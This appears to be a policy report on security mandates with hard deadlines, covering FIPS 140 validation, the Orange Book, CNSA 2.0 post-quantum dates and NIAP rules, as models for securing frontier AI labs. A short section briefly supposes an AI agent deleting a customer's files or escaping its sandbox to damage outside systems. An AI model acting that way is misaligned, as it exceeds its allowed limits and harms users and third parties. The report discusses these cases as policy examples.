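# Security baseline mandates with hard deadlines as a model for AI lab security requirements

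## What a security mandate with a deadline is, and how to tell whether it worked

A dated mandate is a binding requirement to meet a stated security standard by a fixed date. Governments impose such mandates on their own agencies, suppliers and sometimes whole industries, and industry bodies impose them on their members. Most experience with them comes from ordinary computer security, including encryption products, cloud services, contractors' networks and software patches. Policy researchers now study that experience for lessons that could help AI companies, whose most capable models are worth stealing. To that end, *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, compares US security regimes in sectors from nuclear power to payment cards.

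### The parts of a dated mandate

One such mandate covers cryptographic modules, the pieces of software or hardware inside a product that encrypt data, sign it or hold the keys. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) keeps a public list of modules that have passed testing against a federal standard called FIPS 140. Under NIST's schedule, every certificate for the older version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, was due to move from the active list to a "historical" one on 21 September 2026. The rule has six parts, which most dated mandates share.

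- Covered parties: all US federal agencies that protect information with cryptography. Vendors have no legal duty to obtain a certificate, but agencies are supposed to buy only certified modules for new systems.
- Requirement: the module must conform to the newer version, FIPS 140-3. The overview of NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* allows no middle ground, since NIST regards data behind untested cryptography as unprotected text.
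- Date: 21 September 2026. According to NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Transition Effort*, the Secretary of Commerce approved the new version in March 2019, and NIST began to accept modules for it in September 2020. Vendors therefore had six years.
- Checker: an independent laboratory tests the module, and a joint program of NIST and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reviews the result before it issues a certificate. This is validation: testing of a product against a standard by an accredited laboratory, confirmed by a government body. Other mandates rely on an authorization, which is a formal decision that a system is secure enough for a stated use, or on an attestation, which is an organization's own signed statement that it complies.
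- Consequence: agencies should not put a module with a historical certificate into a new system. They may still buy it for an old one, because a historical certificate, according to NIST's *Validated Modules*, is not a revoked one.
- Waiver, meaning official permission to miss a requirement or a date: in law there is none. NIST notes that the federal information security act of 2002 left agencies without the power to waive mandatory standards. In practice an agency may make its own "risk determination" and go on using a historical module.

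The consequence of noncompliance and the waiver are better guides to how strict a mandate is than the requirement itself. Under the FIPS rule, for example, an agency that ran an old module on 20 September could still run it on 22 September if it judged the risk acceptable, even though the rule sounds absolute.

### Why governments set such rules

When a firm fails to protect other people's data, it bears only part of the cost. Economists call the part that falls on outsiders an externality. In 2017, a breach at Equifax, a US credit bureau, exposed the credit reports of 143 million people. *Security Economics* (Moore, 2024) lists several groups that may have borne the cost: the people themselves, other institutions that faced more fraud, and the US government, because the files included some of its employees with security clearances. Since Equifax bore only part of the cost, it had reason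 to spend less on prevention than the total loss would justify.

Card fraud is a rough test of the idea. US banks have long had to refund disputed transactions, while British banks in the 1990s could often blame the customer. Moore reports that fraud rates were much higher in Britain and attributes the difference to the banks' weaker incentive to invest in security. Two countries are a small sample, though Moore adds that the technical side of bank security varies little between countries.

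Competition makes the shortfall worse. Security costs money and can slow a product down, so a firm that pays for it alone may fall behind rivals that do not. Firms can also free ride, because each firm that holds out against ransomware reduces criminals' income, which protects firms that made no effort. Mitch and colleagues see a common requirement as a solution, provided firms trust that their peers must meet it too.

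Software buyers can't easily tell which products are secure, so they can't reward good security, and vendors spend on features that customers can judge instead. *The Economics of Cybersecurity* (Moore, 2010) illustrates the problem with the economist George Akerlof's example of a town with 50 good used cars, worth $2,000 each, and 50 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. Buyers who cannot tell them apart might offer $1,500. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the price falls towards $1,000 and only bad cars remain on sale.

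A certificate from an outside tester is one remedy. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that audits and certificates work as signals because they are hard to fake. This is true only if the certificate is harder for an insecure firm to get than for a secure one. If both can get it with the same paperwork, a buyer can't use it to tell them apart.

A mandate may still be the wrong tool. Moore cautions that hidden information leads firms to buy the wrong defenses, not necessarily to spend too little, and that some insecurity is worth tolerating. Customers could end online banking fraud by giving up online banking, but they would be worse off. Moore also describes alternatives to rules made in advance: liability after the harm, compulsory disclosure, and pressure on intermediaries such as internet providers. Liability works best when a victim can trace the loss to a firm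 that can pay. The case for rules made in advance is strongest where losses are rare, very large and hard to trace.

Some mandates need no market failure to justify them. A government that hands its data to a contractor is a customer, and Mitch and colleagues treat its security conditions as a way to protect that data. FedRAMP, the US program that approves cloud services for federal agencies, and the FIPS rule are both mandates of this kind. Their weakness is that a firm that does not want the government's business can ignore them.

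### What a date adds and what it risks

A deadline makes rival firms bear the cost of security in the same period, whereas without one each firm can wait for a rival to spend first. It also lets a security manager ask for money in a particular budget year and give the deadline as the reason. Both effects depend on firms believing the deadline will hold.

That belief is easy to damage. NIST had ruled that after 2017 certified modules could use only key-establishment methods (ways for two computers to agree on a secret key) from one series of its own publications. In October 2017, two months before the deadline, it suspended the requirement. NIST's *Archived Notices* show that the series had fallen behind and left out widely used methods, some of them more resistant to programming errors. Enforcing the deadline would have pushed vendors away from good practice. Yet in December NIST confirmed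 that it would enforce a different cutoff, for methods of encrypting one key with another, at the end of the month. Vendors reading the notices that winter had no simple way to tell which deadlines NIST would enforce.

The postponed cutoff took effect in July 2022, but FedRAMP (2022) allowed exceptions for cloud providers. If a replacement module was in development and the old one had no known exploit, the provider could list the gap among its open weaknesses and submit a replacement plan for approval.

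Firms that expect such treatment have reason to wait, so work piles up near the deadline. In July 2026, two months before the FIPS cutoff, FedRAMP counted 285 modules under review and 234 more in laboratories. Vendors starting late could explain that queue, but so could slow review, since NIST's *Modules In Process List* promises reviewers only "as resources become available".

Slow certification can leave a firm unable to comply even when it wants to. *When can regulated systems move to post-quantum cryptography?* (Hurst, 2026) describes the case of OpenSSL, a free encryption library used in many products. In April 2025 its developers added post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption and signature methods designed to withstand quantum computers. OpenSSL received the certificate in November 2026, about 19 months later, and vendors still had to build the certified version into their products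 and test it. A customer required to migrate before then might have found nothing suitable to buy. Rushing is also a risk, because a team that replaces working encryption code in the last weeks before a deadline may introduce faults that the old code did not have.

### Prescriptive and outcome-based requirements

A prescriptive requirement specifies the security measure. An outcome-based requirement specifies the result and leaves the measure to the firm.

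The payment card industry's standard, PCI DSS, is largely prescriptive. Merchants, banks and payment processors must control access to their networks, map precisely where card data flows, and run specified tests. They may substitute another measure only if they show that it achieves the same objective.

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, which the US government enforced until its legal authority expired in 2023, were outcome-based. They set 18 performance standards, such as deterring theft and controlling access. Each high-risk facility wrote its own plan for meeting them, and officials reviewed the plan. Mitch and colleagues illustrate the appeal of this approach with a university building that stores dangerous chemicals. They argue that requiring a fence makes little sense on an open campus, where access controls on the building would protect the chemicals better.

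The choice affects what a deadline can mean. An inspector can check on the deadline whether a firm has installed the encryption that a rule names. Whether a chemical plant deters theft is a matter of judgment, so the deadline tends to become one for filing a plan or getting it approved. Plans also take skill to write and review. Smaller health care providers in the United States reported trouble with the risk assessments required by HIPAA, the health privacy law. Flexible wording also does not keep a regime up to date by itself. A 2020 review by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, found that officials had not updated the cybersecurity guidance for chemical facilities in more than ten years.

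### Three kinds of evidence

The easiest measure is the number of certificates issued. NIST reports more than 1,000 active modules and more than 5,000 certified since its program began. Each certificate shows that one module conformed to the standard in the configuration the laboratory tested. It does not cover the supplier's reliability or ownership, or show that a customer's data ever passes through the module. Hurst points out that a single program can contain several copies of OpenSSL, each used by different components.

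Changed practices are the things firms do differently, such as encrypting data, patching servers and requiring more than a password for staff accounts. Inspections, scans and measurements of live traffic provide evidence of these changes, and that evidence can differ sharply from the paperwork. In the early years of HIPAA enforcement, the US health department relied mainly on organizations to assess themselves. Mitch and colleagues recount that when the department began to audit a sample, it found widespread noncompliance, and many organizations lacked basic safeguards for electronic records.

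A security mandate is meant to prevent attacks, but prevented attacks are very hard to observe because an intruder who gives up leaves little trace. Breaches are also hard to count because, as Moore observes, firms often keep quiet about them unless the law requires disclosure. A fall in reported breaches may mean better security, less reporting, or attackers who have moved on to firms outside the mandate. Mitch and colleagues found too little public data on security performance to conclude which regimes protect best.

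Evidence of changed practice also needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what firms would have done without the mandate. Security practices also change for other reasons, such as new default settings in common software. Hurst notes that browsers and OpenSSL's defaults already use post-quantum methods to agree on keys, while systems that must use certified modules have had to wait for certificates. Anyone who measured only adoption might credit a mandate with a change that reached unregulated users first.

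A better test is to compare covered firms with similar firms that the rule does not cover, or to look near the deadline for a jump that the earlier trend does not explain. Even a clear jump may be work that firms would have done a year or two later. That is still a gain, because the systems are safer in the meantime, but it is smaller than it appears from the raw figures.

### Compliance theater

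Compliance theater is effort that satisfies the assessor without making a successful attack less likely or less harmful. The definition doesn't depend on motive, so conscientious people can produce it. A security expert interviewed by Mitch and colleagues described organizations that treat compliance as a "check-the-box" exercise and assume they are secure once they have completed the steps.

Suppose a rule requires companies to review their access logs, the records of who opened which files, once a month. One company does this and occasionally catches a careless intruder, but a skilled one would be gone within a day. The company is complying honestly with a weak standard, so the remedy is to strengthen the standard.

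Companies with very different practices might hold the same certificate. At one, staff compile a log report every month and file it for the assessor, but nobody who could act on it ever reads it. This is theater, and a stricter standard would only produce longer reports. The assessor needs a different test, such as staging an intrusion and timing the response. Another company invents reports for months in which it kept no logs. This is fraud, because the company misstates a fact, and it calls for investigators and penalties.

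### Model weights, agents and sandboxes

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability. Training produces model weights, the numbers that let anyone who has them, including a thief, run the model without the developer. In an earlier RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five levels of protection, SL1 to SL5, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the one before. An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as a command line, a browser or other software. Developers can run an agent in a sandbox, a computing environment that limits what it can reach or change.

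The economic case for mandates only partly applies to these companies. Frontier developers already have commercial reasons to keep their weights from rivals, which is one argument against government intervention. But if someone used a stolen model to attack third parties, the developer would not pay for most of the harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the same problem for AI risks in general, and warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose market share to less cautious competitors.

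Economic models differ on whether a weak rule is better than none. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) contrasts its results with those of a 2025 model in which weak safety regulation backfired. Weak regulation does not backfire in the 2026 paper's own model, which includes competition among the firms that build on an AI provider's product.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds that a race for market share distorts how much care frontier developers take, but it finds far less evidence of this for frequent, minor accidents. That difference matters when deciding where a mandate is needed. An agent that deletes a customer's files may count as a minor accident, since the customer will notice and complain. Stolen model weights do not fall into that category, nor does an agent that escapes its sandbox and damages strangers' systems.

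## FIPS 140: testing cryptographic products before the government may buy them

The US government set a deadline for secure commercial software long before the FIPS 140 cutoff of 2026. In 1983 the National Computer Security Center, an arm of the National Security Agency (NSA), published criteria, later known as the Orange Book, for rating the security of operating systems and related products. In 1987 a government committee ordered agencies that processed national security information to use class C2 products, and officials promoted the order with the slogan "C2 by '92".

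### The Orange Book deadline

C2 was the third class from the bottom on a scale of seven. FOLDOC's online dictionary entry *Orange Book* describes it as individual log-on with a password plus an audit mechanism, which records what each user did. In 1984 government evaluators rated IBM's RACF, an established product that controlled access to files on mainframes, one class below C2. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, recalls that this was probably because RACF let new files contain data left over from deleted ones, and that IBM's engineers thought the fix would slow the machine too much.

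The order did bring in more products. Evaluators completed two to four evaluations a year from 1984 to 1991, six in 1992 and 17 in 1994, so most of the growth came after the deadline. Agencies could comply with little effort because most vendors submitted their standard operating systems. Complying was harder with new versions. Microsoft began selling Windows NT 4.0 in 1996, but the government didn't announce its C2 rating until 2 December 1999, according to Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999). A month later the government withdrew the Orange Book, along with the rest of the Department of Defense's *DoD Rainbow Series* (1985).

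Vendors did change their products. The access controls and audit records that C2 required are now common, though Lipner considers it an open question whether vendors would have added them anyway. Some of the effort served only to pass evaluation. Vendors hired people to write the design documents that evaluators insisted on, but developers didn't use those documents to guide their work.

There is no sign that the ratings prevented attacks. The Common Criteria, the international scheme that replaced the Orange Book, at first worked much like it. Lipner reports that when independent researchers began looking for security holes in commercial products in the late 1990s, evaluated products did no better than unevaluated ones.

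### How a module gets its certificate

FIPS 140 covers less than the Orange Book did. The vendor draws a boundary around the cryptographic module, and the laboratory tests only what is inside it. For example, the laboratory checks that the approved algorithms give the right answers, and that the module can erase its keys and tests itself at startup. 808bits' *FIPS 140-3 is not a security guarantee, and auditors know it* (2026) notes that nobody examines the application that calls the module, the rules on who may use it, or the people who look after the keys.

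The standard has four levels. Level 1 requires approved cryptography but no special physical protection, which suits software. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering. Level 3 adds defenses to keep an intruder away from the keys. A Level 4 device must detect a break-in from any direction and erase the keys. The Go programming language's encryption library has a Level 1 certificate. *Cryptographic Testing*, where the testing laboratory atsec lists its certificates, includes IBM hardware at Level 4.

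A module goes through these steps:

1. The vendor hires an accredited laboratory and gives it the module and its documents.
2. The laboratory runs the tests and sends a report to the joint US-Canadian program, the Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP).
3. The laboratory pays NIST's fee, and the report waits for a reviewer.
4. The reviewer sends comments, which the laboratory and the vendor must resolve.
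5. The CMVP issues a numbered certificate and puts the module on the active list, normally for five years.

Since the vendor pays the laboratory, the government review is also a safeguard against lenient testing.

After five years the certificate moves to the historical list. It can move sooner if NIST retires a method the module uses, though the program has not always applied such dates evenly. According to NIST's transition tables, modules that encrypted with Triple-DES, an aging method, became historical on 1 January 2024 if they were certified to the newer standard, FIPS 140-3, but not if they were certified to the older one, FIPS 140-2. Historical status is common. In spring 2026, an unofficial index by ethanolivertroy counted about 1,070 active modules and 4,100 historical or revoked ones. Agencies may not use a revoked module at all.

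### Flaws that testing caught

In 2002 the program's director, Annabelle Lee, told a conference that 80 of 164 modules submitted for testing had flaws in physical security, random number generation or key management. Route Fifty's *FIPS testing finds lots of mistakes in crypto IT* (2002) also reports that, by her figures, 88 of 332 algorithm implementations had security flaws. NIST's 2011 handout *ITL’s Cryptographic Module Validation Program (CMVP)* reports that 61 percent of modules had security flaws, which vendors corrected during testing.

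The best evidence that FIPS 140 changed practice is that vendors fixed real defects before agencies bought the products. One cryptographic module can go into hundreds of products, so a single fix may protect many customers, including customers outside government.

The figures come from the program itself and do not separate serious flaws from trivial ones. NIST concluded that without testing, the government would have had less than an even chance of buying correctly implemented cryptography. That assumes vendors would not have found the flaws themselves, but vendors may check their own work less when they expect a laboratory to check it. The share of flawed modules also did not fall between 2002 and 2011, as it might have if vendors had learned from earlier tests, although the mix of vendors may have changed.

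### Flaws in validated modules

Sometimes the standard itself was at fault. In 2006 NIST approved a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption keys come from random numbers, so anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys. In 2007 two Microsoft researchers pointed out that whoever chose this generator's constants could have kept a secret that made its output predictable. Press reports in 2013, based on leaked documents, suggested that the NSA had planted such a backdoor, and NIST withdrew the generator the following year. 808bits notes that validated modules had included it. Better laboratory work would not have helped, because a module that implemented the generator exactly as specified conformed to the standard.

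Other failures occurred outside the module boundary. In January 2010 the German security firm SySS broke into encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim that had FIPS 140-2 certificates. A program on the user's computer checked the password and then sent the drive an unlock code. The code was the same for every drive of that type, so an attacker could send it without knowing the password. NIST responded that the weakness appeared to be in the software that authorized decryption, not in the module it had certified, but buyers who had chosen the drives for their certificates were still exposed to the attack.

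The same gap exists in newer devices. *The Certification Ends Where the Code Begins*, a July 2026 essay on Hurst's blog Unmitigated Risk, gives the example of U-Boot, a program that starts many devices and in some cases checks that their firmware is genuine. Several validated modules depend on it. Researchers at the security company Binarly, which Hurst advises, found that before and during that check, U-Boot could mishandle an attacker's files. The modules' certificates did not cover this code.

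Some of the cryptography that certification was supposed to examine also had flaws. In 2017 researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues disclosed ROCA, a flaw in a code library from the chipmaker Infineon. The library produced RSA keys with a hidden pattern, which let an attacker calculate the private key from the public one. Estonia had to suspend the certificates on many of its national identity cards. 808bits lists ROCA among the flaws in FIPS-validated modules, and *sec-certs* (2023) reports that it also affected products with high ratings under the Common Criteria.

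Two years later, *TPM-FAIL* (2019) described how an attacker could extract keys from two makes of TPM, the component that protects keys in a PC, by timing the TPM's operations. Most physical TPMs had FIPS 140-2 validation. The paper attributes the failure mainly to the Common Criteria evaluation, which was meant to cover such leaks, and recommends continually updating evaluations as attacks change.

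In one case the requirements helped cause the flaw. The certified version of the YubiKey, a small device for logging in, ran the self-tests that FIPS demands. The tests left predictable data in memory that the device then used as if it were random. The consumer model did not have the problem.

These cases show that a certificate does not guarantee security, but they do not show how often validated modules fail. Measuring that would require comparing validated modules with similar ones that never went through testing. The closest work, *sec-certs*, matched a public database of vulnerabilities to Common Criteria certificates and identified security requirements associated with fewer and less severe flaws. It compared certified products only with one another, so it cannot show whether certification itself made them safer.

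### Why fixing a bug can cost a product its certificate

A certificate covers only what the laboratory tested, so when a vendor fixes a bug inside the module, the fixed version has no certificate until the program accepts it. Until then, an agency can run either the certified version with a known bug or the fixed version without a certificate.

Some customers do not have that choice. Hurst gives the example of a manufacturer that builds the OpenSSL encryption library into its own program. Updating OpenSSL on the computer does not update the copy inside that program, so the customer has to wait for the manufacturer to release a new build.

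The CMVP has responded by reducing the work for small changes. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2025) has a separate procedure for changes that do not affect security, though these still need minimum testing. It also lets a vendor combine some kinds of update in one submission. A module changed only to fix a publicly listed vulnerability can go through a shorter process with fewer tests. Vendors can also put their own name on a certificate for someone else's module if they leave the module unchanged, an option OpenSSL now offers.

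These procedures shorten the gap but don't close it, because each still requires a submission. Automation might do more. The program already automates its tests of individual algorithms, and *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report for NIST Cybersecurity and Privacy Program* (O'Reilly and Rigopoulos, 2026) counts 1,598 validated algorithm implementations that year, compared with 262 products tested as whole modules. NIST also has a project to automate module validation, which acknowledges that current processes are "out of sync" with the speed of development, according to United States Cybersecurity Magazine's *Tested to Work, Not Tested to Secure*.

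### The transition to FIPS 140-3

Most of the market had to go through this process again when FIPS 140-3 replaced FIPS 140-2. Vendors nominally had six years, but they had less in practice because NIST released the detailed guidance for interpreting the new standard only on 21 September 2020, the day before submissions opened.

In September 2020 NIST was already reporting a "significant backlog" in validation. For another year it accepted new modules under both FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3, and some vendors with existing laboratory contracts could submit under FIPS 140-2 until the end of March 2022. Almost three years after FIPS 140-3 submissions opened, the program had issued only seven validations under that standard and had 189 modules in process, according to eSecurity Planet's *The U.S. Is Falling Behind on Encryption Standards*.

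In June 2024 the CMVP introduced interim validations, which last two years instead of five, for modules that had entered the queue before 2024. NIST credits them with greatly speeding up the work, although vendors who receive them will have to return to the program sooner. FedRAMP (2026) counted 614 full FIPS 140-3 certifications by July 2026 and 521 still in the pipeline, though its separate counts for review and laboratories add up to 519.

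NIST numbers certificates in sequence, so we can roughly estimate how long such a queue takes to clear. atsec's *FIPS 140-2 and FIPS 140-3 Certificates* shows number 4666 on 29 November 2023, and the laboratory's newer list shows number 5470 on 6 August 2026. That is 804 certificates in about 32 months, or 300 a year. By the end of November 2026, NIST (2026) listed 181 modules under review, and its separate list of modules in laboratories had 226.

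| | July 2026 | End of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Under review | 285 | 181 |
| In laboratories | 234 | 226 |
| Total | 519 | 407 |
| Time to clear at 300 certificates a year | 21 months | 16 months |

The calculation assumes that no new modules arrive and that the pace stays constant. But the pace rose sharply before the cutoff. Between 16 July and 6 August the program issued about 17 certificates a week, roughly three times its average. The Go library's certificate, which NIST's record dates to about 12 November, is number 5581, so the pace between August and November was about eight a week. At that rate the remaining modules would take a year. The summer peak suggests that the deadline made reviewers, laboratories or vendors work faster.

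Reviewers cause only part of the delay. Of the 172 modules that NIST named on 30 November, 52 were waiting for a laboratory to deal with comments and another 13 for a new submission, together 38 percent of the list. Hiring more reviewers would not directly move those modules. Other modules do wait a long time for a reviewer. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry*, a log of NIST's review list, shows that an OpenSSL module joined the queue in September 2021, waited 151 days for its review to begin, and took another 188 days to reach the final stage.

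Widely used products still lacked validation after the deadline. Microsoft's modules for Windows 11 version 24H2 had been on the laboratory list since April 2025 and were still on it in late November 2026.

### What agencies did after the cutoff

The best-documented waiver concerns voting machines. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems, issued *Use of Historical Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 140-2 Cryptographic Modules* (2026) in June, three months before the cutoff. The commission normally requires an active module, but a manufacturer might have designed a system around an active module that became historical during testing. The program no longer accepts such modules for re-evaluation, and replacing one partway through certification is slow and expensive.

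The commission will consider historical modules case by case for systems submitted before 1 January 2027. The manufacturer must justify its choice in writing, describe the alternatives it considered and show that the cryptography still meets current NIST guidance. From 1 January 2027, new applications must use active modules. The deadline and the review make it harder for a manufacturer to postpone the change indefinitely.

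FedRAMP gives the companies it oversees more choice. A cloud provider whose new module is waiting for a certificate can keep using the historical module or switch to the new one before it is certified. Either way, it must record the choice as an open vulnerability. FedRAMP describes the backlog as NIST's problem and tells providers that it "cannot and will not" make the decision for them.

NIST advises agencies to keep using FIPS 140-2 modules until replacements become available. SamSearch's *FIPS 140-2 Sunset Presents Compliance Challenges for Government Contractors* also relays an anonymous online post about a defense agency accepting the risk when a contractor has a historical certificate and a newer module in the queue, but the post is weak evidence.

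Evidence of lost sales is weaker still. CIQ's *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* warned that historical certificates would raise questions in defense contractors' audits, but CIQ sells Linux software with validated modules and benefits when contractors worry about this. Agencies do not routinely publish their risk determinations, and vendors rarely announce contracts they failed to win. The documented responses all allow old modules to remain in use for a time, so the cutoff probably affected new purchases more than agencies' existing systems.

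### Certified old code or patched new code

Critics argue that the rule can keep agencies on software that attackers already know how to break. Some buyers also appear to want a certified product without running it in the certified configuration. 808bits cites a sales engineer at a maker of hardware security modules, which are devices that store and use cryptographic keys. The engineer claimed that over 90 percent of customers who bought FIPS-enabled devices ran them with FIPS mode off. This is one unnamed person's estimate, but if it is even roughly right, certificate counts greatly overstate how much validated cryptography is in use.

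The case for the program is that laboratories found security flaws in about half the modules they tested in the early years. A new version of a module may also fix one bug and introduce another. Even 808bits considers "no validation, no purchase" a sensible minimum, because the rule drove a generation of bogus encryption products out of the market.

The defense is most convincing for a new module that no outsider has examined, and much less convincing for a certified module with a small repair, since most of that code has already passed testing and the alternative is to leave a known vulnerability unfixed. FedRAMP's guidance on expired modules at least lets a provider run the newer code, but it labels both a missing certificate and an outdated module as open vulnerabilities. An agency would still need to find out whether anyone can exploit the old version.

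## CNSA 2.0: dates for replacing cryptography that quantum computers could break

A FIPS 140 certificate is evidence that a module runs an approved algorithm correctly, but the module is still vulnerable if someone learns to break the algorithm. A large quantum computer could break several of the most widely used ones. The NSA has therefore published the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), a short list of replacements with dates for adopting them. The list is mandatory for US national security systems, which are those that carry classified information or that military and intelligence missions depend on. From 1 January 2027, new equipment that agencies buy for these systems must comply.

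### Why the dates come before the computers

Public-key cryptography lets two computers agree on a secret key over an open network, and lets a recipient check who signed a message. Most of it relies on RSA or elliptic curves, and a large enough quantum computer would break both. Longer keys would not help, according to the NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024). Symmetric ciphers such as AES, where both sides already share a key, are much less vulnerable.

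Engineers have so far built only small quantum computers, and experts disagree about when a large one will arrive. But an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. Suppose an embassy uses elliptic-curve cryptography to encrypt a cable in 2028 that must stay secret for 25 years. If a large quantum computer exists by 2045, anyone who recorded the cable can read it eight years too early. Switching to quantum-resistant algorithms in 2029 would not help, because the switch protects only later messages.

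For signatures, the main risk is to equipment that stays in use for many years. Recording a signature now gains an attacker little, because they can't forge one until they have a quantum computer. But a device checks its firmware, the built-in software that starts it, with a method that the manufacturer often cannot change after the sale. A radio built in 2027 with an elliptic-curve check might still be in service in 2045, and it would accept malicious firmware from an attacker who could by then forge the signature. The NSA therefore treats firmware signing as more urgent than other signatures.

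### The algorithms on the list

| Task | Required algorithm | What its security rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting data | AES with 256-bit keys | Symmetric cipher |
| Agreeing on a key | ML-KEM-1024 | Structured lattices |
| Signing anything | ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices |
| Signing software and firmware | LMS or XMSS (as alternatives to ML-DSA-87) | Hash functions |
| Computing a fingerprint of data | SHA-384 or SHA-512 | Hash functions |

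A lattice is a regular grid of points, in this case with hundreds of dimensions. Breaking the lattice methods means solving problems such as finding the grid point nearest to a given position, which is easy on graph paper but extremely hard in so many dimensions. A structured lattice follows an algebraic pattern, which makes the method more efficient but also gives attackers something to exploit.

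LMS and XMSS rely on hash functions, which cryptographers have studied for much longer. But the signer must keep track of which parts of the key it has used, because using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures. A company that signs a few firmware releases a year can do this more easily than a busy web server.

The NSA chose only some of NIST's standards. It excludes SLH-DSA, another hash-based signature method, and does not plan to add FN-DSA, a lattice method it considers easier to implement incorrectly. More generally, it argues that each extra algorithm makes it harder for equipment from different vendors to work together.

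### Suite B and the staggered dates

The NSA's earlier list, Suite B, dates from 2005 and relied on elliptic curves. In August 2015 the agency announced that it would move to quantum-resistant algorithms, and advised vendors that had not yet adopted elliptic curves not to spend much on doing so. The interim list that followed, CNSA 1.0, allowed RSA again, with long keys. Vendors that had switched promptly had paid for a change that slower competitors could now skip, which is an awkward precedent for an agency that wants vendors to move early.

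CNSA 2.0 followed in 2022, with separate dates for different products. Encryption Consulting, which sells migration services, says software signing, firmware signing and networking equipment should use only the new algorithms by 2030. Web services, cloud services and operating systems have until 2033. PQC Mandate Tracker's *NSA Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0*, an unofficial list, gives deadlines for the first steps of January 2025 for software and firmware and January 2026 for networking equipment.

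By December 2024 the national policy on cryptography for these systems, known as CNSSP 15, had added dates that apply across product types. The NSA summarizes them as follows:

- 31 December 2025: the NSA will not enforce the transition before this date for systems that already have an approved validation.
- 1 January 2027: new acquisitions must comply.
- 31 December 2030: agencies must have phased out equipment and services that cannot support the new algorithms.
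- 31 December 2031: agencies must use the new algorithms.
- 2035: every national security system should be quantum-resistant, a goal that a presidential memorandum set in 2022.

The 2031 date for web services and operating systems is two years earlier than the original one. Stern (2026), in slides on the NSA's timeline, distinguishes the last two steps. Equipment should be capable of quantum resistance by 2030, and systems should actually be resistant by 2031. The distinction is useful because a router can support a quantum-resistant algorithm that its owner never switches on.

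### The 2027 purchase date and its exceptions

*The 2027 Procurement Gate* calls a system that arrives on 2 January 2027 without the new algorithms "non-compliant on arrival", but in practice that depends on several exceptions in the FAQ.

- The 2027, 2030 and 2031 dates all apply "unless otherwise noted". For new deployments, the notes will appear in protection profiles, which are lists of security requirements for one type of product, such as a firewall.
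- A system with a current validation against a profile stays approved for as long as the validation lasts.
- The NSA can permit other cryptography in written guidance.
- An agency can ask for a waiver for equipment already in use.
- Some virtual private networks may keep an older method of agreeing on keys and add ML-KEM-1024 to it, because the larger keys do not fit in the protocol's first message.

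Other terms are unusually strict. The 2024 policy revoked the previous eight years of waivers. Owners of systems that did not meet CNSA 1.0 had six months to comply with CNSA 2.0, or 90 days to request a new waiver, so those furthest behind got the least time. The NSA also refuses waivers to operators of national security systems that want to sign code with LMS or XMSS on hardware without FIPS validation. Commercial vendors have more flexibility in their own signing systems, and Stern (2024) announced added detail on this in *New FAQ for CNSA 2.0*.

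The officials who authorize each system to operate must report regularly on adoption and tell the NSA about any deviation. The FAQ mentions no fines, but a vendor that misses the date loses sales for these systems.

Some of the technical instructions are late too. *CNSA2 Cert and CRL Profile* (Jenkins, 2026) sets out how digital certificates should use the new algorithms. In July 2026 it was still a draft, due to expire on 6 January 2027, five days after the purchase rule begins. Authors can renew such drafts, but a vendor that follows one may have to change its product when the final version appears.

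### NIAP Policy Letter 33: a delay or a phase-in?

Commercial security products for these systems must also pass evaluation under the National Information Assurance Partnership (NIAP), a US government program that checks products against protection profiles and lists those that pass. atsec's *CNSA Compliance to be Mandatory Starting in 2027* describes a new NIAP rule, Policy Letter 33, with its own dates.

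| Date | What changes at NIAP |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2027 | No new evaluations of products that fall short of CNSA 1.0 |
| 1 July 2027 | No new listings for those products |
| 1 January 2028 | No new evaluations unless every cryptographic function meets CNSA 2.0 |
| 1 January 2029 | No new listings for products that fall short of CNSA 2.0 |

NIAP will accept products with the older algorithms for a year after agencies are supposed to stop buying them, and will keep adding them to its list for two years after that purchase date. This looks like a delay, but atsec recalls that vendors expected CNSA 2.0 to become compulsory around 2030, so for them the letter brings the deadline forward by two years. NIAP had never firmly promised 2027 either. atsec (2023) reported that NIAP hoped to update all its profiles by then, but that the schedule was "not set in stone".

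Policy Letter 33 is best understood as a phase-in. The FAQ already let exceptions in the profiles override the 2027 date, but gave no end date for them. The letter sets a fixed date after which evaluation is closed to the older algorithms. It also gives vendors a reason to move early, because products that fully meet CNSA 2.0 go to the front of the queue for NIAP's reviewers.

Two weaknesses remain. NIAP has not decided when it will remove older products from its list. And during 2027 and 2028, procurement staff will have to check a product's algorithms themselves, because they will not be able to tell from its listing whether it meets the purchase rule.

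### Two presidential documents of June 2026

On 22 June 2026, President Trump set separate deadlines for civilian systems by signing the executive order *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (White House, 2026). The Federal Register (2026) lists it as Executive Order 14412, but Digital Watch's *US sets post-quantum cryptography deadlines for federal systems* gives the number as 14409.

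The order covers federal systems that agencies have designated as high value assets or rated as high impact, excluding national security systems. Covered systems must use post-quantum methods to agree on keys by 31 December 2030 and to sign by 31 December 2031. The earlier deadline for key agreement makes sense because traffic recorded today could be decrypted later, while quantum computers cannot yet forge signatures. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes the order as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030, which is too broad because some federal systems, such as an ordinary agency website, may be neither high value nor high impact.

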